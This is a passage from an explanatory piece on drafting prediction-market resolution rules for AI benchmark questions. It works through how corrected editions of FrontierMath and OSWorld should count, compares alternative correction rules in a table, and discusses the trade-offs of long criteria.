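> This question uses FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, in the edition Epoch AI was using on 29 January 2026. That edition has 300 problems, and scores come from the 290 private ones. Only scores on Epoch AI's leaderboard count, and they must be posted by 14 July 2026 for a model that was public by 30 June. If Epoch AI publishes a corrected edition by 30 June that keeps at least 90% of the problems, whether repaired or unchanged, and scores them in the same way, all thresholds apply to that edition from then on, but a threshold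 already met stays met. Corrections by anyone else do not count, nor do new tests, new tiers or editions that keep fewer than 90% of the problems. If Epoch AI stops testing models on the edition in force more than 60 days before the deadline, any threshold not yet met is annulled. Otherwise the question resolves on the highest published score. A named resolver who holds no position in the market applies these rules, publishes each ruling within seven days and has the final say.

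Version 2 kept 295 of the 300 problems, or 98%, so it qualifies as a correction. GPT-5.5 Pro had already met the 45% and 50% thresholds on version 1, and its 87.7% on version 2 meets the other two. Epoch AI was still adding scores for the GPT Pro models when it released version 2, and the two extra weeks make it unlikely that a delay would have decided the answer. Using two editions in turn can't produce contradictory answers here, because a score that meets a higher threshold also meets the lower ones, and a threshold that has been met once continues to count as met.

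The result depends on how the question writer defines an acceptable correction. Epoch AI repaired or removed 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, and a cautious writer might have limited the share that could be changed.

| Rule on corrections | Edition in force at the deadline | 45% and 50% | 60% and 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of the problems remain, repaired or not | Version 2 | Yes | Yes |
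| No more than 20% of the problems change | Version 1 | Yes | No |
| Epoch AI publishes the correction at least 30 days before the deadline | Version 1 | Yes | No |
| Fixed version, with no exceptions | Version 1 | Yes | No |

Any of these rules would have been reasonable in January, when Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. The 20% limit would have looked generous. Traders would at least have known the rule before they bet, and they could have worked out its likely effect after Epoch AI announced on 11 May that about a third of the problems had errors.

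### What such a clause costs

The sample clause is about 190 words long, while the invented ClerkBench question needed only two sentences of criteria. Long rules are easy to misread. One trader on Manifold's OSWorld market initially missed that it accepted complete systems as well as single models, and that Verified results counted. The trader bought Yes after noticing this.

Long criteria may also discourage forecasters, though there is little evidence for this. The OSWorld market attracted 34 traders despite its detailed rules, while the Manifold market on a 50% score on SWE-bench, which left even "AI SWE model" undefined, attracted 16. But the markets covered different benchmarks and years, so the comparison shows little about the effect of length. A platform could reduce the burden by writing one standard clause and linking to it from every benchmark question, leaving only the edition,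 item count and source to fill in.

The clause can also tie a question to a faulty test. Epoch AI judged about 10% of OSWorld's tasks invalid even after the July 2025 update, and the clause would keep those tasks in the test until its makers fixed them. It would also exclude good corrections by outsiders, such as those to MMLU's virology questions.
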